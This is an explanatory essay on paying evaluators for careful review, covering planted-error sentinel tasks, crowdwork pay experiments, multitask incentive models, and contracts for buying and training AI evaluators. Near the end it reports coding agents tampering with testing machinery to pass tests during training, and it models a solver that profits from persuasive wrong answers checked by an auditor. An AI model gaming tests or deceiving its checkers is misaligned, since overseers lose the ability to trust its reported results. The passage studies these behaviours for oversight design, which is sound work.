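*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes planting errors so that checkers always have a reason to look. Its system, TrueBit, occasionally forces the party doing a computation to submit a wrong answer and pays a large prize to whoever catches it.

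Yin, Su and Li apply the same idea to people who review AI output. With probability *ρ*, the principal turns an item into a sentinel task, which means that she shows the reviewer an AI answer she knows to be wrong. The reviewer earns a bonus *b* for correcting it. Reviewers know *ρ* and *b* but can't see which items are sentinels, so they have to decide how carefully to read before they know whether a bonus is at stake. In the example they choose

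> *e* = *ρ* × *b*

With a sentinel rate of 0.1 and a bonus of 8 dollars, effort is 0.8. Average pay per item is 0.1 × 0.8 × 8, or 64 cents, whatever *p* is. At an AI error rate of 0.01, review is worth buying if an error costs more than 80 dollars, before counting the cost of the sentinels. Under accuracy pay, the threshold is 9,980 dollars.

For the reviewer, checking work with planted errors is much like checking a worse AI. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong 10.9% of the time. The principal gets the attention that a reviewer would give an unreliable AI, and she can remove the planted errors afterwards because she knows which ones they are.

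Sentinels also reduce the harm from mistaken beliefs about the AI, a problem that *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies. Under accuracy pay, a reviewer who believes the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, when the true rate is 1%, will put in half the intended effort. With sentinels, effort depends on the sentinel rate, which the principal can announce.

### Simulated savings

Yin, Su and Li tested sentinels by simulation on two datasets. They used the first, a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election, to estimate the share of people who approved of the candidates' post-election messages. They used the second, a protein dataset, to estimate how strongly one chemical modification is associated with a structural property that is expensive to measure. In both cases, a model predicted the answers and simulated reviewers corrected some of its predictions.

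Their method combines sentinels with a rule that favours sending items for review when the model's prediction is likely to be furthest off. They compared it with three alternatives that paid reviewers enough to induce effort of 0.8 but used no sentinels. To produce equally precise estimates, their method needed about 80% less budget on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data.

The strategic reviewers in these experiments were simulated. Each one corrected an AI error with exactly the probability that the theory predicted from the payments, and the experiments did not test how real people respond to a sentinel bonus. The savings therefore show what the method would achieve if people behaved as assumed. In one robustness test, reviewers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives.

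The savings may also be smaller than reported. The budget equation includes the expected sentinel bonuses, but the printed algorithm omits them when calculating how many items the principal can afford. At the recommended bonus, the expected bonuses are as large as the fixed payment per item. If the simulations followed the printed algorithm, the method spent up to twice its stated budget, and the true savings could be as low as 60% and 40%.

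### The part played by the pay floor

The collapse depends heavily on the rule that pay can't fall below zero. Suppose the error rate is 0.01, and the principal pays 80 dollars for each right answer but charges the reviewer a flat 79.52 dollars per item. The incentive stays the same, as with the fines in the running example, but average pay falls from 79.84 dollars to 32 cents, which exactly covers the cost of effort. A better AI therefore doesn't raise the price of care for a risk-neutral reviewer who can bear losses.

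The reviewer would receive $0.48 for a right answer and owe $79.52 for a wrong one, about once in 500 items. Someone paid by the item would be very unlikely to sign that contract. A large firm that sells review services might, because it could cover the occasional penalty with income from thousands of other items. The paradox is probably most severe where organisations pay individuals directly.

With a pay floor, most of the rising cost is rent for the reviewer. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model where people and AI do different parts of an investment project. Better AI makes the project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent. But AI can also move capital towards workers with higher or lower rents, so the overall effect can be positive or negative.

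### Paying only for corrected errors

Accuracy pay is also expensive because it ignores whether the AI was wrong. When the AI is right, a right final answer is no evidence of care, so by the informativeness principle the principal should also consider the AI's original answer. She could pay 80 dollars for each AI error the reviewer corrects and nothing otherwise. At an error rate of 0.01, a reviewer whose effort is 0.8 corrects an error on 0.8% of items and earns an average of 64 cents an item, the same as with sentinels. The contract satisfies the pay floor, and average pay stays at 64 cents for any error rate *p* if the principal adjusts the reward.

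However, the principal now has to find the AI's errors. If she audits items at random, she must check about 100 to find one. She can check fewer by looking only at the answers the reviewer changed, which would be about eight in a thousand if reviewers changed only wrong ones. Either way, someone has to work out the right answer to each item checked, whereas with sentinels the principal knows it from the start.

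Risk aversion makes rewards for genuine errors more expensive still. The two contracts compare as follows over 100 items:

| | 80 dollars per corrected AI error | 8 dollars per corrected sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | 64 | 64 |
| Standard deviation of pay | 71 | 22 |
| Chance of earning nothing | 45% | 0.02% |

A careful reviewer who earned nothing for 100 items would need considerably higher average pay to accept these terms, and the problem gets worse as the AI improves.

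### When reviewers recognise the sentinels

With sentinels, the price of care no longer depends on the AI's error rate, but it does depend on how hard the planted errors are to recognise. If reviewers recognise half the sentinels, the chance that any remaining item is a sentinel falls from 10% to 5.3%, and effort on those items falls from 0.8 to 0.42. To restore effort to 0.8, the principal has to raise the bonus to 15.20 dollars, which raises average pay from 64 cents to 1.37 dollars. If reviewers recognise nine sentinels in ten, keeping effort at 0.8 raises average pay to 7.13 dollars. If they recognise every sentinel, no bonus works, as with gold questions.

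Yin, Su and Li simulated a mild version in which reviewers think an ordinary item is 20% less likely to be a sentinel than the principal intended. The results were somewhat worse but still better than those of the alternatives.

TrueBit faces the same danger. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel" and say the errors must appear truly random to checkers. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) warns that in another kind of blockchain system, if only some participants make deliberate mistakes, such as those run by the system's foundation, checkers may inspect only their work.

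The safest sentinels are real mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected. They look natural, but good AI produces few of them. At an error rate of 0.01 and effort of 0.8, 900 ordinary items yield about seven corrections. A 10% sentinel rate requires 100 sentinels for those 900 items, so the principal would have to use each old mistake about 14 times. At an error rate of 0.001, she would have to use each one about 140 times, and reviewers might start to remember it. The collection would also leave out the kinds of error that reviewers usually miss.

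Alternatively, the principal can alter a correct AI answer. This gives her as many sentinels as she has items with known answers, but the alterations have to resemble the AI's own mistakes. If the answer is a number, even a careful reviewer may accept a small change, while any reviewer can spot a large one without effort. Yin, Su and Li argue that this resemblance matters less when finding an error takes far more work than fixing it, as in proofreading. A planted error may then be easier to fix than a real one, as long as finding it requires the same careful reading.

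### What sentinels use up

A sentinel takes up a reviewer's time but gives the principal no new information about the item. Yin, Su and Li exclude sentinel items from their estimates and give the remaining items more weight to compensate. The principal can use fewer sentinels if it pays a larger bonus. The table is based on the assumptions that each sentinel costs 2 dollars to prepare and that the principal keeps effort at 0.8.

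| Sentinel rate | Bonus | Total cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.30 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.67 |

With a risk-neutral reviewer, making sentinels rarer is always cheaper, so no rate is best. Garbuz and colleagues found the same with random inspections. In practice, risk aversion and limits on what the principal can credibly promise restrict how rare sentinels can be. At a sentinel rate of 1%, the reviewer faces the same gamble as with the 80-dollar reward for corrected AI errors.

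### Reviewers who contradict everything

The model assumes that a reviewer never changes a right answer. If that assumption fails and there are only two possible labels, a reviewer can reverse every AI label without looking, correct every sentinel, and earn 80 cents an item. A careful reviewer keeps only 32 cents after the cost of effort. Reversing every label also earns any reward for corrected AI errors.

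The principal can close the loophole by adding items on which she knows the AI is right, and withholding all bonuses for a batch if the reviewer changes any of those answers. With one such item in the batch, a reviewer who reversed every label would earn nothing and one who reversed half of them at random would average 20 cents an item, so careful reading would again pay best. But reviewers sometimes change a right answer by mistake, and they would want compensation for the bonuses they lost. The loophole is smaller when the reviewer has to write a correction or redraw an outline, because rejecting the AI's answer doesn't reveal the right one.

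## Do people evaluate more carefully when paid for performance?

All these contracts depend on evaluators weighing pay against effort and choosing whatever leaves them best off. A company's own records are a poor test of whether they do, because a bonus can improve the work the company receives even if no one works harder. Better workers may take the job because they expect to earn the bonus, and the company may use the results to drop its worst workers.

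Suppose half of a company's annotators match the answer key 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and all of them are already as careful as they can be. The average is 80%. If a performance bonus drives the weaker half away, or the company removes them, the average rises to 90%. The company benefits, but the gain comes entirely from which annotators remain, since none of them takes more care than before.

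Many well-known results could reflect both greater effort and a change in who does the work. Edward Lazear found that performance at an autoglass company improved after it switched from hourly pay to pay per unit installed, but such a switch can also change who joins and who leaves. The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues mainly shows that gold questions help pick out good annotators. To isolate the effect on effort, researchers must assign pay at random among people who have already agreed to take part, and include everyone's work in the results.

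### Experiments with online workers

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested performance pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Base pay was usually 50 cents, and some workers could earn another dollar for good work. In most of the experiments, workers learned about the bonus only after accepting the task. In the image experiment, the researchers first recruited a pool of workers and then invited random groups to differently paid versions. Similar numbers finished in each group, so selection is unlikely to explain the differences.

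| Task | Workers | Standard for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Was more time linked to better work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 typos in an article | 1,000 in six groups | 75% of the typos that others found | 1.3 more typos | Yes |
| Say whether 20 pairs of images differ | 800 invited, in four groups | 80% correct | Better than every other group | Yes |
| Transcribe handwriting | 220 | 90% of words correct | None detected | No |
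| Transcribe accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | None detected | No |

Ho and colleagues conclude that performance pay helps only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. Handwriting left little room for improvement, since workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. With speech they got only 75%, but they apparently either understood a word or didn't, however hard they tried. In the running example's terms, *pH* was barely above *pL*, so no reasonable bonus could have made extra effort worthwhile.

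The link between time and quality is only a correlation, since conscientious people may be both slower and better. But a company can still use it as an inexpensive test, by running a small pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether the people who take longer do better. Difficulty probably matters in a similar way. *How different types of participant payments alter task performance* found that incentives had more effect on moderately difficult tasks than on very easy or very hard ones.

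The size of the bonus mattered too. In a follow-up with 451 proofreaders, a bonus of 5 cents did little or nothing, and on average each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, with diminishing returns. Another follow-up varied the share of typos required. Asking for 25% or 75% worked about equally well, although the result for 25% was statistically weaker. Asking for all of them produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. The same could happen with the demanding contracts that theory recommends for risk-neutral evaluators with a pay floor. If five audits must all match, an evaluator who doesn't calculate the odds may think the bonus is unattainable.

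### Why did a higher flat payment work?

Proofreaders who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more typos than those who received only the base payment. According to the incentive compatibility constraint, a higher flat wage should have no effect on care. Ho and colleagues suggest that flat pay on Mechanical Turk isn't really flat, because a client can reject poor work and pay nothing. If workers produce quality *q*, they expect

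> base × P(accepted | *q*) + bonus × P(bonus earned | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

where the probabilities are the workers' own guesses. Someone who thinks that care raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95% expects to gain 7.5 cents from it when the payment is 50 cents, and 22.5 cents when it is 1.50 dollars.

As a test, the researchers told some workers that finding a single typo was enough to get paid. Those workers found 1.5 fewer typos at the low flat rate and 1.3 fewer at the high one, so the threat of rejection does seem to motivate care, much like the threat of removal from a platform. But the same figures imply that the extra dollar led workers to find about 1.5 more typos even when their pay was guaranteed. They may not have trusted the guarantee, or they may have felt that generous pay deserved good work. In the image experiment, a surprise dollar worked no better than a dollar announced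 in advance. This is evidence against gratitude for the surprise itself, but workers may still have been grateful for a good rate.

Conditional pay was cheaper. Workers given an unconditional flat payment cost $1.50 each, while those with a performance bonus cost 97 cents. The extra spending per additional typo found was about 77 cents with the flat payment and 36 cents with the bonus.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reached a different conclusion in two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so they may have felt no better paid than the others. The form of pay did affect quality, and a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Ho and colleagues attribute the disagreement about pay levels to what workers believed about how good their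 work had to be. If instructions or tutorials make that clear, a higher rate gives workers no reason to aim higher.

Small bonuses also explain some disappointing results. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes and found that most made little difference. The performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30. The two exceptions, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), were a penalty for disagreeing with other workers and the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to predict others' answers and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. Workers under each of these schemes averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08. Both schemes share the weak point of peer prediction, which is that they depend on other workers looking at the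 items.

### Reviewers who work with AI

Experiments with people who check or use AI output have had more mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They used the sentences for which an AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Some raters could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. Without AI assistance, the bonus raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With either of two kinds of AI assistance, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus than without it.

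The contract may have been part of the problem. A rater who is right 67% of the time and judges 25 sentences reaches 80% accuracy only about 12% of the time. One who judges just six sentences succeeds about 36% of the time, because small samples vary more. The bonus therefore gave raters a reason to do fewer ratings. Raters slowed down, and their unassisted accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. That gain is barely statistically significant and is one of many comparisons. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

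Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when 450 people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. In an earlier experiment in the same series, consulting the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the later experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the share who rejected it rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. But everyone who was paid for correct answers also received feedback, so people may have become more careful because they saw the chatbot make mistakes, not because they were paid.

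Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films. The AI's advice on these questions was nearly always wrong. Three experiments compared people with and without money at stake. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

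When people had AI advice, monetary stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in the first of these experiments, from 11% to 16% in the second and from 7% to 14% in the third. With stakes, people also asked for advice less often when they could choose whether to get it. But in the first two experiments, people with neither AI nor stakes got 28% right, so the stakes reversed only about a third of the drop in accuracy caused by access to the AI.

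In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically. People with money at stake declined only 7% of the questions and got most of the rest wrong, so they lost roughly 6.5 cents a question on average. They would have lost nothing if they had always said "I don't know".

Their beliefs help explain this. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and stakes reported average confidence of about 74 out of 100. If that means a 74% chance of being right, they expected to gain almost 5 cents by answering. A larger bonus for accuracy does not correct such beliefs, which is one more reason to consider sentinels.

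### The linear model

In the cases discussed so far, pay depended on a measure of everything the evaluator is supposed to do, but often the measure covers only part of the job. For example, an evaluator may have to choose the better of two answers and explain why, while the company checks the choice against an answer key and nobody checks the explanation.

The usual starting point is a 1987 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who wanted to explain why so many real contracts are linear. As Holmström explains, a salesperson with a monthly target can delay sales until next month once the target is met or out of reach. A commission, like a rate per check, gives no reason to delay. In their model, the agent can adjust effort over time, and linear pay is the best contract under certain assumptions about attitudes to risk.

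Suppose the measured result is effort *e* plus bell-curve noise with variance *σ*², and pay is *α* times the result plus a fixed amount *β*. To the agent, the contract is worth

> *αe* + *β* − *c*(*e*) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

where *r* measures risk aversion and the last term is the risk premium. The agent raises effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so that *c*′(*e*) = *α*. If each unit of effort is worth a dollar to the principal, the best rate is

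> *α* = 1 ÷ (1 + *rσ*²*c*″)

Here *c*″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If *rσ*²*c*″ is 0.25, the principal should pay the agent 80 cents per dollar of measured value. If the variance is four times as large, she should pay 50 cents. She should pay a lower rate when the measure is noisier, but with only one task the best rate never reaches zero.

### When only part of the work is checked

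Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled an agent who divides effort between tasks that are easier or harder to measure. They showed that the best amount of performance pay can be zero, which is the argument for hourly pay over piece rates.

Take the evaluator who has to choose an answer and explain the choice. Suppose *a* minutes of attention to the choice and *d* minutes to the explanation are worth √*a* + √*d* dollars to the company. The evaluator doesn't care which part the time goes to. Out of interest or conscience, they willingly spend 4 minutes on an item, and each minute beyond that is harder than the one before. Spending *T* minutes in total costs them

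> 0.05 × (*T* − 4)² dollars

With a flat wage, the evaluator works for 4 minutes and is willing to split them as the company asks, 2 and 2. If the company can measure attention to the choice accurately and pays 20 cents a minute for it, the evaluator works for 6 minutes and spends all 6 on the choice.

| Contract | Minutes on the choice | Minutes on the explanation | Value of the work | Value minus effort and risk |
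|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 20 cents a minute for the choice only | 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 27 cents a minute for both, measured perfectly | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.66 | 3.30 |
| 3 cents a minute for both, measured badly | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

The bonus for the choice increases attention by 50% but leaves the company worse off. Even a bonus of a tenth of a cent would move all the attention to the choice and cut the value of the work to about $2. A company that wants to pay for performance has to pay for both parts at the same rate, and it has to set that rate for the worse of the two measures. In the last row, measurement is so noisy that the risk premium is ten times the cost of the extra effort, and the best rate is nearly zero.

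The flat wage is better only because the evaluator is willing to do some work without a bonus. If they would spend less than about 1.4 minutes on an item without one, the company would do better to pay a bonus for the choice and give up on the explanation. Real tasks also compete less for the evaluator's effort than these do. Someone who reads carefully to choose well will usually find the explanation easier to write, so a bonus for the choice can also improve the explanation.

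Holmström notes that firms can also change the job. A company could have one person choose and another write the explanation, so that paying for the first task takes no attention from the second. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide for researchers who study decisions made with AI, suggests paying bonuses for in-depth explanations when the reasoning behind a decision matters. But the company would need a way to judge depth, and if it measured length, people would probably just write longer explanations.

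### A bonus for independent work

A badly chosen measure can distort even a single task. Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts customers hadn't asked for. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, found a milder distortion among 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's help. For each image, participants could accept the AI's label or classify it themselves.

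The researchers start from a simple account of why people over-rely on AI. If a right answer earns 6 cents, a wrong one costs nothing and solving the task takes effort worth 1 cent, then solving it is worthwhile only if the person's chance of being right is at least 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, higher than the AI's. They therefore moved part of the reward into a bonus for correct answers that people reached on their own.

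| | Pay for a right answer | Extra if solved independently | AI label accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 pence | none | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3 pence | 3 pence | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3 pence | 6 pence, only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The fixed bonus made people reject good advice. Assuming the same effort per image, someone who is right 60% of the time would do better to solve an image themselves even when the AI is right up to 87% of the time. People could also choose to solve an image and then enter the AI's label anyway, and the rate of such matching answers rose from 17% to 45%. Honest agreement also produces matches, and people who solve more images will match more often, but some participants said they were after the bonus.

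The effect on behaviour was large, but the effect on accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report both accuracy differences as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, with 60 people in each group. An ordinary comparison of groups that size would not distinguish differences this small from chance, and the reported test statistics would normally require several thousand people per group. The targeted bonus worked best on images where people tend to outperform the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%, but that result also needs to be tested in a larger study.

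### Can a bonus weaken the motive to be careful?

The evaluator gives the 4 minutes freely because of what economists and psychologists call intrinsic motivation. The multitask model treats this motivation as fixed, but some psychologists argue that payment can reduce it, or crowd it out, because people start to see the task as something they do only for money.

In the example, suppose that any bonus cuts the time the evaluator gives willingly from 4 minutes to 3. A bonus of 5 cents a minute on both parts adds half a minute, so the evaluator works for 3.5 minutes, less than with no bonus. The company has to pay 10 cents a minute to get back to 4. So if crowding out occurs, small bonuses should do harm and large ones may help.

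Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students fifty questions from IQ tests. According to Ho and colleagues, students who received a very small payment for each right answer did worse than students who received none, while those who received a sufficiently large payment did better. Holstein and colleagues cite work by Liang and others showing that the effect of financial rewards on effort depends on how interested workers already are in the task.

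But considerable evidence favors performance pay. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 papers and found that it improved average results on tasks where effort helps. Ho and colleagues found that their 5-cent bonus had little effect but did no clear harm, and that larger bonuses helped. A small bonus can also fail because it isn't worth the effort.

These studies are limited evidence about professional evaluators. Someone who spends nine minutes comparing pictures for a stranger feels little duty to do the job well, so a bonus can't weaken it much, whereas a doctor who grades medical answers for months may feel a strong duty that a bonus could weaken. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared volunteers with paid workers, but this doesn't settle the question because the two groups probably differ in other ways. A better test would give a bonus to randomly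 chosen long-serving evaluators and later withdraw it, while tracking the aspects of quality that the bonus didn't reward.

### How annotation companies say they pay

Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for companies that buy training data, recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It says annotators paid a fixed price per task rush, take shortcuts and choose the easy items, and that the price has to change whenever the instructions change. This reasoning is close to the multitask argument for weak incentives. The guide acknowledges that hourly pay gives annotators no reason to work quickly, and suggests managing this by hiring experts, keeping them interested and watching for outliers.

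Mercor has a financial interest in its advice because it takes a fixed percentage of what annotators earn and therefore gains when clients pay more. Its own guide says this kind of arrangement can lead suppliers to recommend overqualified people. The guide gives no data to support its claims about how annotators behave.

The guide also describes mixtures of the two systems, each with a drawback:

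| Addition | What it should do | Drawback according to Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus per task on top of hourly pay | Discourage slow work | People may rush, so it may need a quality requirement |
| A cap on paid time per task | Discourage slow work | People avoid complex tasks |
| Pay per task adjusted for quality | Encourage good work | Annotators dispute the ratings |
| A bonus for reaching a number of hours | Secure a minimum amount of work | It can be poor value |

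*Counting on Consensus* (2026), an independent review of annotation methods, also recommends hourly pay, at rates based on how long the work actually takes, but is more sceptical of caps. It reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce both performance and satisfaction. It also finds that bonuses can help when the task suits them and the criteria are clear.

Research projects publish their pay rules in more detail than companies do. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, paid contributors 50 to 70 cents for each question-answer pair, or offered them co-authorship instead. The rate rose with the number of pairs and applied to all of them, so a contributor's 501st pair raised their base pay from 250 dollars to 300.60 dollars. Beyond 2,000 pairs, the project paid only 50 dollars per extra thousand. It offered small bonuses for technical work and for covering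 more subjects, but none for accuracy, so contributors' reasons to be careful had to come from elsewhere, such as review or their own interest.

*MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems search text and images, paid annotators 7 dollars an hour, with a quality adjustment of about 10%. They took about ten minutes per question, so the adjustment was worth about 12 cents a question. If care raised the chance of receiving it from 50% to 90%, as in the running example, an annotator would gain less than 5 cents a question by being careful.

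## Do these results hold for AI evaluators?

A human annotator who gains 5 cents by being careful both does the extra work and receives the money. When a language model does the evaluating, it is less clear who gets the pay and who bears the burden of the extra work. The answer differs for a company that sells AI evaluations, a model still in training, and a finished model that reads a promise of payment in its instructions.

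| | Company that sells AI evaluations | Model in training | Finished model with a promise in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money | A score that changes later behaviour | Words |
| Cost of care | Computation | None, unless training adds one | None that the model bears |
| Outside option | Other customers | None | None |
| Pay floor | Usually zero, but a firm can give refunds | None, since scores can be negative | Nothing to limit |
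| Attitude to risk | Close to neutral | Training follows the average score | Nothing at stake |

### Buying evaluations from a company

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The buyer can't see which model produced the text. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that pays for summaries from the most advanced model while the seller sends some requests to a cheaper one. The seller saves money by using the cheaper model, just as an annotator saves effort by guessing.

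The agent here is a firm with costs, profits and other customers, so the theory applies directly. The main difference is that a small model is much more accurate than a coin flip. Suppose a large model matches the answer key 90% of the time, a small one matches it 80% of the time, and the large one costs $2 more per batch. With one audited item, the smallest bonus that makes the large model worth using is $20, and average pay is $18 if pay cannot go below zero. If the bonus instead requires twenty audited items to all match, average pay falls to $2.21. That contract pays $18.17 about one time in eight and nothing otherwise, a risk that a firm selling thousands of batches can bear.

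The buyer rarely knows the seller's costs. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen assume that she knows only an upper limit on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. They prove that the lowest average pay that works for all costs within that limit is

> highest possible extra cost ÷ (1 − *pL*/*pH*)

This is the formula for average pay in the running example, with the limit in place of *c*. When there are several cheaper models, *pL* is the value for the one most likely to pass, and the buyer picks the test that minimizes the ratio. If her limit is 50% too high, she overpays by 50%.

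They calculated such contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, estimating costs from electricity use. Not knowing the exact costs raised the price by about 15% on two sets of programming tasks. The easier set needed the more expensive contract, because the small models did almost as well on it as the large one.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies inspection contracts like those described earlier to this market. In one test, the buyer wants answers from GPT-4o, but the seller could use either of two cheaper OpenAI models. The best contract pays 3 cents for any long answer without checking it. It sends short answers to an evaluator and pays 47 cents for those that beat a reference answer. Short answers are worth checking partly because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest model, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o.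 If a good answer is worth $2 to the buyer, she does 14% better than under the closest contract that doesn't adapt.

### When the seller also chooses how long the model reasons

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the seller choose both a model and the number of tokens *x* it spends on a question. The buyer sees only accuracy and pays the seller a share of its value. For each model, they assume that

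> accuracy = *M* × (1 − *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

*M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, *k* is how quickly it gets there, and *x*₀ is the number of tokens it uses before it gets anything right. The seller adds tokens until the last one costs as much as it earns. If its share is slightly larger, the seller usually adds a few more tokens, but at one particular share it switches to the better model and accuracy jumps.

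They fitted the curve to small open models on two question sets. The table uses their figures for two Llama models on mathematics problems. The better model (3B) costs four times as much per token as the weaker one (1B).

| Seller's share | Model used | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Left for the buyer, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1B | 509 | 43% | 37 |
| Just under 36.7% | 1B | 695 | 47% | 30 |
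| 36.7% | 3B | 592 | 70% | 45 |

The buyer does best by paying just enough to cause the switch. If she could specify the model in the contract and leave only the token count to the seller, she would offer a share of about 23% and keep 49 points. She keeps about 4 points less than that because she cannot see which model the seller uses.

Sreenivas and Larson then replaced the seller with a simple learning algorithm that tried different models and token budgets over 2,000 rounds. It switched models at a share of 40.9%, compared with the 36.7% that the theory predicts. For most other pairs of models, the switching point was also within 10 to 15% of the prediction. A second algorithm, which replaced the buyer, settled near the best share. Both algorithms are designed to maximise profit, so the experiment shows that the best choices are easy to learn, but not how real firms behave. When a stronger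 language model made the seller's decisions, it mostly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

The experiments also had an answer key for every question, which a buyer of preference labels would lack, and checking against it cost nothing.

### Training a model by reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that responses with high scores become more likely. The model can't decline the training, so there is no participation constraint, and there is no pay floor either. In some common methods, the general level of the scores doesn't matter. Group-relative policy optimization, for example, compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to all their scores doesn't change the training.

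Incentive compatibility still matters for AI evaluators, since careful judgements have to score higher on average than careless ones. Rents and the risk premium lose their meaning. When scores are random, training needs more examples to separate good behaviour from luck, but nobody has to compensate the model for the randomness.

Unlike a person, who gives up time to read carefully, a model gives up nothing by reasoning for longer, so even a small reward for right answers should favour longer reasoning if it helps at all. The usual exception is a length penalty, which developers add to save computation. Suppose a judge scores 1 point for matching the answer key, and 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.9. The extra reasoning is worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.0002 points per token. On a comparison that splits attentive people 55 to 45, the same reasoning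 raises the chance by only 0.05, so the limit is eight times lower. A uniform length penalty will therefore eliminate careful reading of close comparisons first. The principal imposes this penalty herself and can remove it.

Training can also reinforce a shortcut that saves no effort, if it scores better. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examines how Qwen's coding agents behaved in training, where the reward depended on passing a set of tests. Agents passed about 60% of the time overall, 72% when they had looked up an existing solution, and 41% when they had tampered with the testing machinery. Training would therefore tend to reinforce looking up solutions. These are correlations, though, and agents may tamper mainly when a task is already going badly. After the team added a quality filter for tasks and monitoring of behaviour, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating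 fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%. For an AI judge, the corresponding shortcut might be to prefer the longer answer.

A person who reads a contract can compare all the options before starting, but training moves in small steps from whatever the model already does. This can make a demanding bonus a poor choice. Under the five-audit contract, an evaluator who reads 30% of the items gains by reading slightly fewer, although reading all of them would be best. If a length penalty replaced the $2 of effort, a model that started at 30% would learn to guess. A rate of slightly more than $5 for a full score avoids this problem, because reading one more item brings a net gain from any starting point.

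### A solver and an auditor

If the evaluator is a model in training, its rewards affect the model it evaluates too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to send an answer for a full check. In the basic model, the full check always reaches the right verdict. The solver gains something extra, Ω, from a persuasive wrong answer. The auditor earns a reward for a catch, loses points for a false alarm, and pays a cost for each audit. In equilibrium,

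> chance that the solver behaves well = (catch reward − audit cost) ÷ (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)
>
> chance of an audit = Ω ÷ (solver's reward for passing − solver's reward when caught)

Suppose the auditor gains 4 points for each catch and loses 1 point for each audit and another for each false alarm. The solver then behaves well 60% of the time. If Ω is 1 and the solver loses 4 points when caught, the auditor checks 25% of the answers. Doubling the solver's penalty cuts the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves good behaviour at 60%, because the auditor responds to the larger penalty by checking less often. To raise good behaviour to 90%, the designer has to increase the auditor's reward per catch from 4 points to 19.

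Two models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, because their behaviour can keep circling it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. A control program picks one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that have recently worked well.

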